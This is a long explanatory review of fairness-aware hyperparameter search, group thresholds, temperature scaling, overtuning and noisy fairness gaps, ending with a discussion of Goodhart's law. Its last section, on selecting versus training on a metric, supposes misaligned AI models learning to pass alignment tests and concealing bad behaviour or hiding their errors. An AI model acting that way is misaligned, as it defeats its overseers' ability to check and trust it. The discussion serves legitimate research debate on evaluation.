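Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes distorted the comparisons. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal but allowed the other methods a small gap, which is an easier problem. The other methods also often started from a different base model, so their better results could come from better scores rather than from how they treated fairness.

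Cruz and Hardt correct the first mistake with a linear program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any limit on the two equalized odds gaps. They correct the second by "unprocessing", which means taking a model that some method has made fair, dropping the fairness limit and choosing the group thresholds that maximize accuracy. Suppose model K has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.20, and model L has an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.05, so neither dominates the other. If unprocessing raises L's accuracy only to 0.79, K has the better underlying scores, and K with thresholds set for a gap of 0.05 should match or beat L.

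Cruz and Hardt tested this on five prediction tasks from US census surveys, including income and employment. Each task had 0.6 to 2.3 million records, with people grouped by race. They used boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and combined with five fairness methods, for a total of 20 algorithms. They trained 50 random configurations of each algorithm, or 1,000 models per task. Further tests with only two racial groups and on a medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models.

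For each task, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, ignoring its fairness. They then computed its best thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data. On every task, with these thresholds, this model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within the 95% confidence intervals.

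Cruz and Hardt also meant the random configurations as an indirect test of fairness-aware tuning methods, including Fairband and FairBO. André Cruz was also the first author of the two Fairband papers, and the later result doesn't contradict the gains reported there. Fairband found good trade-offs among the models it could train, but on the census tasks a developer who is allowed to use group thresholds could get trade-offs at least as good from one accurate model.

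Cruz and Hardt did not run FairBO or Fairband, and they studied only equalized odds on tabular data. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate base model came from a fairness method applied to boosted trees. The results therefore support ignoring the fairness gap when choosing a model, but they give weaker support for leaving fairness methods out of the search. Extra computation may partly explain why these methods did well, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

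*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states the older view that methods which act during training typically reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's results from 11,000 models are strong evidence against this for error rates on tabular data, but the question is open for images and text.

### Objections to group thresholds

Perrone and colleagues raise three objections to adjusting thresholds. The lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, and it often doesn't know this. Using the group in the decision may invite legal challenges. They also call adjusting thresholds "inherently sub-optimal". FairBO avoids the first two problems.

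Developers have found ways around the first objection. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes OxonFair, a toolkit that infers a person's group when the record lacks it, then applies that group's threshold. This still treats people differently by presumed group, so it doesn't clearly answer the legal objection. *CAFP* (2026) proposes querying the model twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averaging the two predictions. Averaging cannot remove the influence of features that correlate with the attribute, such as a postcode, because they are the same in both queries.

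Whether the third objection holds depends on the quality of the scores. Cruz and Hardt accept that thresholds are suboptimal for some losses and predictors, but found no such case in their data. They suggest that boosted trees already come close to the best possible predictions on tabular data like theirs. But if a model separates good payers from defaulters well in group a and poorly in group b, thresholds cannot add information about group b, so they can equalize both error rates only by making the decisions for group a worse. A search that found better scores for group b would avoid this levelling down.

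Adjusting thresholds can also widen a fairness gap in ordinary use. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran Fairlearn's threshold tool on models with default hyperparameters in eight evaluations. When the statistical parity gap started above 0.2, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap started below 0.05, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

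Most of the failures with large starting gaps came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of 14 cases.

The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' performance. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data, which the forest fitted perfectly, and the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When the thresholds were chosen on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.007. For logistic regression and boosted trees, however, held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements than those chosen on the training data. These counts are a rough guide because there are only 14 cases, and five of them use the same law school data.

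The critics' complaint about gaps applies to this step too, as one apparent success shows. A boosted-tree model of loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, although only 20% of borrowers default. Part of the rise comes from the tool's objective, balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and borrowers who repay equal weight however many there are of each. Narla did not run the comparison needed to separate this effect from that of the fairness limit.

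Narla also ran into the randomized decisions that Perrone and colleagues criticize. Fairlearn's tool randomizes decisions near the threshold, and Narla's results changed between identical runs until the code fixed the random seed.

### Refine, then calibrate

The argument for correcting calibration later is more precise, because the loss itself splits into a part that a later step can remove and a part that it can't. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from this split. Let $f(X)$ be the model's stated probability and $C$ the actual frequency of the outcome among all cases that receive the same prediction. Then

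$$\mathrm{Risk}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[d(f(X),C)\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[e(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $d$ is the extra loss from predicting $f(X)$ when $C$ is right, and $e(C)$ is the loss that remains when predicting $C$. Refinement error is low when the predictions separate the classes well. The split holds for any proper loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probability.

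Stopping training at the lowest validation loss can discard a model that would be better after recalibration. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Early in training, a model predicts 0.7 for half of the cases and 0.3 for the rest, and both match the true frequencies. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its loss is 0.21. Later it separates the cases better, so the true frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, but it predicts 0.95 and 0.05. Its refinement error is now 0.1875 and its calibration error is 0.04, for a total loss of 0.2275. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss keeps the early model, but correcting the later model's probabilities would lower its loss to 0.1875. The early model can't improve in the same way because it is already calibrated.

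This happens because a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. That makes it overconfident on new data, even while it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues show mathematically that the two errors can also reach their minima at different regularization strengths in logistic regression. Calibration error usually reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, while refinement error usually does when only a few are informative. A search that picks the regularization strength by validation loss therefore settles on a compromise that minimizes neither error.

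The correction they use is temperature scaling, which changes all of a model's probabilities with one number $T$:

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A program chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. In the example, a $T$ of about 2.7 turns 0.95 into 0.75. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Berta and colleagues fit $T$ after every pass through the data and keep the version of the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They tested this on two image networks and three datasets, with ten training runs each. Both columns of the table give the average test loss after temperature scaling, so the difference comes only from when training stops.

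| Network and dataset | Stopped on ordinary loss | Stopped on loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The loss fell by 2% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on SVHN. These gains are modest but require no extra training runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed about the same.

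Loss after temperature scaling can also be used to choose hyperparameters. On tabular data, Berta and colleagues trained 30 random configurations per method and used this loss to select both the configuration and the stopping point. This helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 records. Results on smaller datasets were noisy because they used the same validation set to choose the model and fit $T$.

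Later work suggests that the benefit depends on how badly calibrated the models are. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. On image classifiers with several classes, the best method beat about 95% of its competitors, while the uncorrected models beat fewer than 20%. On yes-or-no predictions by older tabular models, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected probabilities, and several made them worse. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found no consistent gain from temperature scaling when researchers had chosen when to stop training a group of networks by its combined performance, because good selection had already achieved what the later correction would have.

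### What a later step cannot repair

Thresholds and temperature scaling take little compute because they change only how a model's scores become decisions or probabilities, without altering the information in the scores. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models that screen content for harm and found that all of them were badly overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The rates of false alarms and missed harmful content did not change, because scaling keeps the items in the same order of confidence.

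Worst-group accuracy can be only partly corrected after the search, so the search still matters for this metric. A developer can give the worst-served group the threshold that maximizes its accuracy, but cannot improve accuracy further using the same scores. In the lending example, each group is already at its best threshold with 75% accuracy, so only a model that separates applicants better could raise the worst-group figure.

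Adversarial accuracy has no comparable correction. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted class of every input unchanged, so any altered image that the network misclassified before will still be misclassified afterward. Moving a threshold makes it harder to push a prediction in one direction but easier to push it in the other. Some defenses can be added to a finished model, for instance by taking the majority prediction over many noisy copies of each input, but they multiply the computation needed for every prediction and usually work well only if the model was trained on noisy inputs. Adjusting the outputs of the final version of Rice and colleagues' networks could not have recovered the robustness they lost by training for too long.

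## Do the gains hold on new data?

Searches that score fairness and later steps that adjust a finished model both rely on measurements from a limited sample of people. FairBO's reported gains were measured on the same data that guided the search, and Fairband's models were much less fair on COMPAS test data than on validation data. Developers therefore need to know how much of a measured gain will remain on new data. More data helps with this, but it cannot show whether the metric captures what matters to the people affected.

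### Overtuning

A search replaces its best configuration whenever another one gets a better validation score. Validation scores contain chance errors, so the replacement may really be worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. Suppose three configurations in turn hold the position of best so far:

| Best so far | Validation error | True error |
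|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Overtuning is the true error of the current best configuration minus the lowest true error of any configuration that has held the position, which here is 0.01. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest true improvement on the first configuration:

$$\frac{0.17-0.16}{0.20-0.16}=0.25$$

The search has lost a quarter of its gain. A value above 1 means the selected configuration is worse than the first one tried, and Schneider and colleagues call such cases severe. The third configuration's validation error is also 0.02 lower than its true error, but this alone does no harm, because the search would still choose the right configuration if every validation error were too low by the same amount.

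Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed the published records of seven large tuning studies, using test data to estimate true error. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because overtuning is measured relative to that improvement and the ratio is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. Some of the excluded runs may have moved from a good first configuration to a worse one, so the share of all runs in which tuning did harm is uncertain. Results also varied widely by study, with almost no overtuning in one and overtuning in more than half of the runs in two others.

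To find the causes, the researchers examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their estimates imply that the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 records than with 500. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains five models, validating each on the part left out of its training. Repeating this five times with different divisions lowered the odds by 38%, compared with a single split into 80% training and 20% validation data. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off before the 500th configuration. The odds were several times as high for boosted trees as for a regularized linear model.

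Bayesian optimization could overtune more than random search because it keeps returning to configurations that scored well, perhaps by luck. In the subset of runs that compared them, two Bayesian methods had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model in Bayesian optimization smooths out some of the noise by pooling results from similar configurations.

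All of these searches optimized a single score of predictive performance. A fairness gap is usually noisier, because its precision depends on how many people from the smaller group are in the validation data.

### How noisy a fairness gap is

The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, so only people with a positive outcome count. If $n_a$ and $n_b$ such people come from the two groups and their true positive rates are $p_a$ and $p_b$, the standard error of the gap is

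$$\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}+\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

With 100 people from one group, 1,000 from the other and rates near 0.7, the standard error of the difference between the groups' rates is about 0.048. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. Unlimited data on the larger group would lower it only to 0.046, while 1,000 people from each group would lower it to 0.020.

Suppose a developer tries 50 configurations that all have a true gap of 0.10 and accepts any with a measured gap below 0.05. Each configuration has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, about seven will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is above 99.9%. The developer would then report a gap less than half the real size, although the search had found no configuration with a smaller true gap.

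In practice the errors are correlated, because a search usually scores every configuration on the same validation set. If that set contains many easy cases from the smaller group, every configuration's gap looks too small. The chance that at least one of the 50 passes falls to about 76% if the correlation between any two configurations' errors is 0.5, and to about 37% if it is 0.9. The chance cannot fall below the 15% for a single configuration, because correlation does not make the validation set more representative.

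Correlated errors also do less harm to a ranking than to a fixed limit. A ranking is misleading only to the extent that the errors differ between configurations. Suppose the true gaps of the configurations vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores have a standard error of 0.048. If the errors are independent, about half of a configuration's measured advantage over the average is real:

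$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.048^2}\approx 0.52$$

If the errors in the configurations' measured scores have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the error variance affects the comparison, and about 92% of the measured advantage is real. The share that is real therefore depends on how much the configurations truly differ and how strongly their errors are correlated.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes models trained on small subsets of the data and scored on the full population, which removes sampling error from the scores. On many datasets, the gap in selection rates varied much more between models than accuracy did. Tuning for a smaller gap can therefore often find a real difference between models.

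The evidence on similar errors concerns only accuracy. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for image and language tasks and measured how much choosing configurations on the test data inflated the results. There was no inflation in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because choosing on the validation data led to the same configuration. On a paraphrase recognition task, the share was only 13%. In 20 of the 24 network-benchmark combinations in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of the networks barely changed.

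Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so a search has fewer independent chances to select a model that scored well by luck. However, their comparison of the inflation with run-to-run variation is lenient, because run-to-run variation can make a result look better or worse, while the inflation always makes it look better. Their test sets also contained far more cases than the smaller group in many fairness datasets.

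An apparent gain on a very small sample can turn out to be a loss on new data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests a program that tunes the instructions given to a language model. On a task of classifying bank customers' questions, the program chose instructions using 16 validation examples. Validation scores implied a gain of 5 points over the starting instructions, but the chosen instructions did 1.6 points worse on new examples. With 256 validation examples, the overstatement fell from 6.6 points to 2.4, though chance could explain that difference. A fairness test gets just as little information from a group with 16 positive cases.

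### When a front stops being a front

With several objectives, noise can also change which configurations belong on the Pareto front. Earlier, configurations A, B and D formed a front on validation data. Suppose the developer now scores them on test data:

| Configuration | Validation error | Validation gap | Test error | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.120 | 0.15 |
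| D | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.140 | 0.06 |

Someone who chose B for its smaller gap would have done better on both scores with A on the test data. A constrained search that limited the gap to 0.09 would also have chosen B, whose test gap is 0.15.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that this makes search methods hard to compare. A researcher could drop the dominated configurations after testing and compute the hypervolume of the rest, but a developer has to choose before seeing the test results and might pick one of the dropped configurations. A search method could also gain an unfair advantage by returning as many models as possible, because the test data would then be used to select among them.

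Their protocol computes two fronts from the configurations the search returned. The optimistic front contains those that no other returned configuration dominates on test data, here A and D. The pessimistic front contains those that dominate none of the others on test data, here B and D. With the earlier reference point of 0.20 error and 0.25 gap, the optimistic hypervolume is 0.0142 and the pessimistic one is 0.0134, compared with 0.0185 on validation data. The approximation gap is the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes. It is zero if every configuration on the validation front stays non-dominated on test data.

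Feurer and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on the 1,000 records of German Credit, using 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They tuned a random forest by random search, with precision and recall as the two objectives.

| Configurations tried | Validation hypervolume | Pessimistic, test | Optimistic, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
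| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

The validation hypervolume can only grow as the search continues, but between 200 and 500 configurations the pessimistic hypervolume fell and the approximation gap grew to 10% of the optimistic hypervolume. Under the protocol, one model counts as better than another only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, a linear model beat the forest after 50 configurations, the forest won after 200, and neither won after 500.

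This evidence comes from one small dataset, chosen because its size makes results vary, and the researchers left fairness objectives to later work. It still casts doubt on comparisons of search algorithms based only on validation hypervolume, including the main comparisons in the population-based training study by Dushatskiy and colleagues.

### What theory guarantees

Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, asked how the front measured on a sample relates to the true front. They assume that each objective $i$ has a bound $C_i$ on the difference between its measured and true value, which holds for all candidate models at once with high probability. Then for every model $h^*$ on the true front, the measured front contains some model $\hat h$ that is nearly as good on every objective:

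$$L_i(\hat h)\ \le\ L_i(h^*)+2C_i\qquad\text{for all } i$$

Either $h^*$ is on the measured front, or some model on that front scores at least as well on every measured objective. The measurement error is at most $C_i$ for each of the two models.

A model on the measured front may be far from every model on the true front. Súkeník and Lampert prove this with an example that has two objectives, low error and low complexity. The labels are coin flips, so every model has a true error of one half and the true front contains only the simplest models. On a sample, more complex models fit the random labels better, so they appear on the measured front although they are no more accurate on new data. A developer can expect the measured front to contain a good approximation of each real trade-off, but each configuration on it needs another check before someone chooses it.

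The guarantee is weak when $C_i$ is large. For a true positive rate measured on $n$ people, a standard bound that holds for $m$ configurations with 95% probability is

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With $n=100$ people, the bound is 0.14 for one configuration, 0.19 for 50 and 0.23 for 1,000. With 1,000 people and 50 configurations, it is 0.06. Trying more configurations weakens the guarantee slowly, but having a small group weakens it a lot. The formula requires the developer to fix the configurations before looking at the validation data, so it covers random search but not Bayesian optimization.

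### Disparities that vanish only in development

A company can exploit this noise, deliberately or not, by trying many models and reporting the one whose disparity happens to be small on its own data. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat analyses until one looks statistically significant. Simson and colleagues demonstrated a different manipulation, in which the model stays the same and only the evaluation changes.

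Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on ten random splits of Boston mortgage records, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. Logistic regression had an average test gap of 20.1%, about twice that of the other three types, but on its best split its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. On German Credit, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.2%, but a gap of only 0.8% on its best split. A developer who used only one split could therefore have chosen logistic regression as the fairest type, even though its average gap was the largest.

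Fairness gaps can also widen when models are applied to a different population. The researchers trained and tested models in one county, then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. When they moved income models from California to Tennessee, the fairest model type in California was no longer the fairest. The gap grew in all eight comparisons. Averaging over more splits of the original data would not have prevented this, because every split would have come from the same population.

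The experiments show that a single data split can reverse the order of model types. They do not show how often a hyperparameter search goes wrong, because these models were trained with fairness constraints. US courts have long asked people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is larger than chance would produce. Black and colleagues note this imbalance and want companies to meet the same standard when they claim that a model is fair.

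### Whether fair settings transfer between datasets

Copying a good configuration from earlier work would avoid a new search, and this sometimes works for prediction error. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method for choosing sets of configurations that have low error across many tabular datasets. The method worked better with repeated resampling than with one validation split, and noise in the validation scores appeared to explain most of the difference.

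The evidence is less encouraging for fairness. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same hyperparameters affect fairness when the data change slightly. They inferred a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, from each of six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The data often could not settle the direction of an influence, such as whether gender affects recorded occupation or the reverse, so they generated artificial datasets from several equally plausible graphs. They then tuned logistic regression for fairness and ranked the hyperparameters by their influence on the equal opportunity gap.

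The ranking of hyperparameters by influence changed between plausible versions of the same dataset. For Adult, the optimization algorithm and the regularization strength were among the four most influential settings in one version, but neither was in the top four in the other. The setting that controls whether the model includes a constant term ranked in the top four on five datasets in one version, but on only one dataset in the other. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that no hyperparameter choice is universally fair or unfair. They describe logistic regression's hyperparameters as robust in the introduction, but their results contradict this.

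Their method looks for pairs of datasets that disagree, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are. It also covers only logistic regression, while earlier work by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that some settings of decision trees and random forests consistently made models less fair. Perrone and colleagues' advice to include regularization in the search still makes sense, but a regularization strength that worked on one dataset may not work on another.

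The gains from fairness corrections made at a later step can also fail to hold when the data changes. Monjezi and colleagues applied Fairlearn's group thresholds to 15 combinations of model type and dataset, and the effect on the gap was consistent in only five. For logistic regression, the thresholds widened the equal opportunity gap by 0.27 on one artificial version of the Adult dataset and narrowed it by 0.10 on another. Another method, which aims to equalize error rates while preserving calibration, had a consistent effect in two of the 15 combinations.

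### Remedies

Cross-validation is the simplest remedy because it uses every record for validation. If a single 20% split contains 100 positive cases from the smaller group and 1,000 from the larger, five-fold cross-validation uses 500 and 5,000. The standard error of the gap falls from 0.048 to about 0.021, but each configuration must be trained five times. Repeating the cross-validation averages out variation in training but adds no new people.

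Reshuffling gives each configuration a new random split. Across all the settings Schneider and colleagues examined, it slightly increased overtuning. With a single validation split and ROC AUC, a ranking metric, it lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final choices, even though validation scores overstated test performance by more than they did without reshuffling. This matters for a fairness limit because reshuffling makes the errors in validation estimates less correlated across configurations, which increases the chance that one will meet the limit by luck. A developer who reshuffles during the search should therefore measure the fairness gap again on other data before claiming that a model meets the limit.

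Other ways to reduce overtuning have had limited or mixed results. Stopping the search early reduced the amount of overtuning by about a quarter in the one setting that Schneider and colleagues could test. Reserving a separate set of data for the final selection made results worse in an earlier study they cite, because it left less data for the search.

A confidence limit addresses the noise in a constraint directly. Instead of asking whether the measured gap is below $\delta$, the developer requires

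$$\text{measured gap}+1.645\times\text{standard error}\ \le\ \delta$$

which gives about 95% confidence for a single model. With a standard error of 0.048, the added margin is 0.079, so even a model with a measured gap of zero cannot meet the limit of 0.05 that Perrone and colleagues used. If the measured gap is 0.02, the smaller group needs about 700 positive cases, and the larger group ten times as many. A search that checks 50 configurations on the same data needs a wider margin, and the simplest correction raises the 700 to about 2,450. This protects people in the smaller group against a lucky measurement, but it may also reject models that really are fair because the data are too few to prove it.

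A final test on untouched data doesn't need the correction for 50 attempts, since the developer measures only the selected model, but it does need the 700 cases. If the model fails and the developer returns to the search, the test set becomes validation data, and the next claim needs a new test set. Black and colleagues also recommend that companies record every analysis they run and commit to a testing plan in advance. They suggest that regulators test models on populations the developer has not seen, which would help with both lucky results and changes in population.

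### An experiment that would settle the question

The research still lacks a large comparison in which the true fairness gap is known. Researchers could treat a census dataset with millions of records as the whole population and draw development samples with 50, 100, 500 or 2,000 positive cases from the smaller group. On each sample they would run three procedures with the same compute: a search on error alone, a search with a fairness limit, and a search on error followed by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. They would then score every selected model on the rest of the population and repeat the process hundreds of times with new samples.

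For each procedure, the researchers would report relative overtuning on both the gap and error, the share of selected models that break the fairness limit, and the error at each true gap. They should vary the number of configurations and the validation method, then repeat the scoring on data from another state or a later year. Tuning would pass if its models had smaller true gaps than those from the search on error alone, at similar error and with the sample sizes developers actually have. If the advantage appeared only with 2,000 positive cases, developers with smaller groups would do better to collect more data than to search longer. The comparison with group thresholds would also show whether noise affects tuning more than the later correction.

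## Is selecting on a metric safer than training on it?

A developer can use a proxy such as a fairness gap to select among trained models, as a hyperparameter search does, or add it to the training loss so that gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to improve it. Critics who invoke Goodhart's law object to both. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, argue that selecting on a metric makes it much less unreliable than training on it does.

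### Resampling until a model passes

Their argument starts with a developer who has a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models trained on randomly chosen ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps training models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, and needs to train about 5.6 models on average.

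The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. If a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights would make it pass, gradient descent may make only that change. Every model would then pass, but still only 10% would be aligned. The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, whereas the 10% depends on a guess about what gradient descent would do.

As an analogy, someone who wants to reward a French speaker can ask strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed will probably speak French. If a poster announces the sentence and the reward in advance, anyone can look up the translation, so the test no longer identifies French speakers. Fairness penalties can similarly make a metric less informative, as when Zietlow and colleagues' image classifiers narrowed the gap between two groups by getting worse for both.

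The advantage of selection depends on how common aligned models are and how good the test is. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Combining tests helps if they make independent mistakes. In the first example, requiring a pass on two independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but developers would need to train about 11 models on average to get one that passes both.

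Defenders of selection concede that real searches differ from random resampling. A search usually uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, and it looks for the highest score instead of accepting the first model that passes. They think search is still closer to resampling than gradient descent is, and that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

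A stronger objection is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, since the same community invents them from the same knowledge. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each failure is evidence that the ideas are bad, so the chance falls to 10% for a model that passes after one failure and about 1% after two. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so resampling without a limit yields an aligned model only 10% of the time, no better than training on the test. The number of failed attempts therefore matters as much as the final pass, and a developer should report both.

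### When training on the test may be better

Other alignment researchers reply that the first example fixes the share of aligned models at 10%, although training on the test might raise it. They use Bayes' rule in odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

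Training on the test usually lowers the first ratio on the right, because more misaligned models learn to pass. It can also raise the second, because the penalty may push some models toward the intended behavior. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. The table compares four cases, with invented numbers for the last two.

| Use of the test | Share aligned before testing | Pass rate of aligned models relative to misaligned | Share aligned among models that pass |
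|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 times | 50% |
| Training on it changes only the score | 10% | equal | 10% |
| Training on it helps and weakens the test | 40% | 2 times | 57% |
| Training on it helps and ruins the test | 40% | equal | 40% |

If the test becomes useless, training on it beats selection only when it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. A test can even become misleading if misaligned models learn to pass more often than aligned ones. For example, a test that rewards models for admitting few mistakes may fail an honest model and pass one that hides its errors.

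The choice also depends on the budget. A company that can afford only one large training run may have to use whatever model comes out, so the share of aligned models before testing matters most. By that measure, training on the test does better in the table. A company that can afford many runs can do better than resampling at random by learning from failures which ideas to drop, as Bayesian optimization does with hyperparameters.

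The answer may also depend on when in training the test is used. A small model early in training may be unable to cheat a test that a more capable model could, so training on the test at that stage might shape the model's behavior and do less to teach it to conceal bad behavior. This is speculative, and it doesn't obviously apply to fairness gaps, which even a weak model can close.

Developers can also train on some metrics and reserve others for selection or a final check. This works only if the reserved metrics have different weaknesses from the ones used in training. If a developer penalizes the statistical parity gap in training, checking the equal opportunity gap adds little, because a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone has a gap of zero on both. Worst-group accuracy would be a better check.

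### What the winner of a large search scores

The debate so far concerns a test that models pass or fail. For a score, the simplest model is

$$\text{metric}=\text{goal}+\text{error}$$

Here the goal is what the developer wants, and the error is whatever the metric gets wrong about it, even with unlimited data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal for a given metric score. If both parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, it is

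$$\mathbb E[\text{goal}\mid\text{metric}=m]=m\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The same ratio determines how much of a measured fairness advantage is real rather than sampling noise, but more validation data cannot reduce the error that comes from the metric differing from the goal. If the goal and this error both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of a high score reflects the goal. The best of 100 models on the metric would score about 3.5 on the metric and 1.8 on the goal, on average. A developer who could measure the goal directly would pick a model that averages about 2.5 on it.

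Under these assumptions, a longer search always helps. The gap between the metric and the goal grows, but the winner keeps doing better on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this depends on the error having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are more common, the winner of a long search tends to be a model with a huge error.

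To see the reversal, suppose instead that 99% of models have no error, and the other 1% have errors that are unrelated to the goal and spread between 10 and 1,000. The table compares the winner's average goal value in the two cases.

| Models tried | Goal of the winner, normal error | Goal of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
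| 300 | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

When errors in the metric are rare but large, a short search does better than it would with normally distributed error, because most scores are exact. After 1,000 models, though, the winner is almost certainly one whose score has an error, and it does no better on the true goal than a model picked at random. Random search is enough to cause this, even though it uses no gradients or earlier scores.

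Accepting the first model that reaches a threshold is safer here than taking the maximum. If the developer accepts the first model with a metric above 1, the search takes about six models on average, and the accepted model has an average goal of 1.43, compared with 0.92 for the model with the highest metric out of 100. But under normal error, the same threshold gives an average goal of 0.92, compared with 1.77 for the highest of 100. A constrained search with a fixed limit on the fairness gap has some of this protection because it doesn't favor gaps far below the limit, whereas a weighted sum favors smaller gaps even when they are suspiciously small.

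El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They derive several cases:

- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off.
- If the error instead follows a power law, where extreme values are much more common, the goal rises and then falls back to the level of no selection at all.
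- If both follow power laws, the metric stays an excellent guide when the goal has the thicker tail, and selection becomes harmful when the error's tail is sufficiently thicker.

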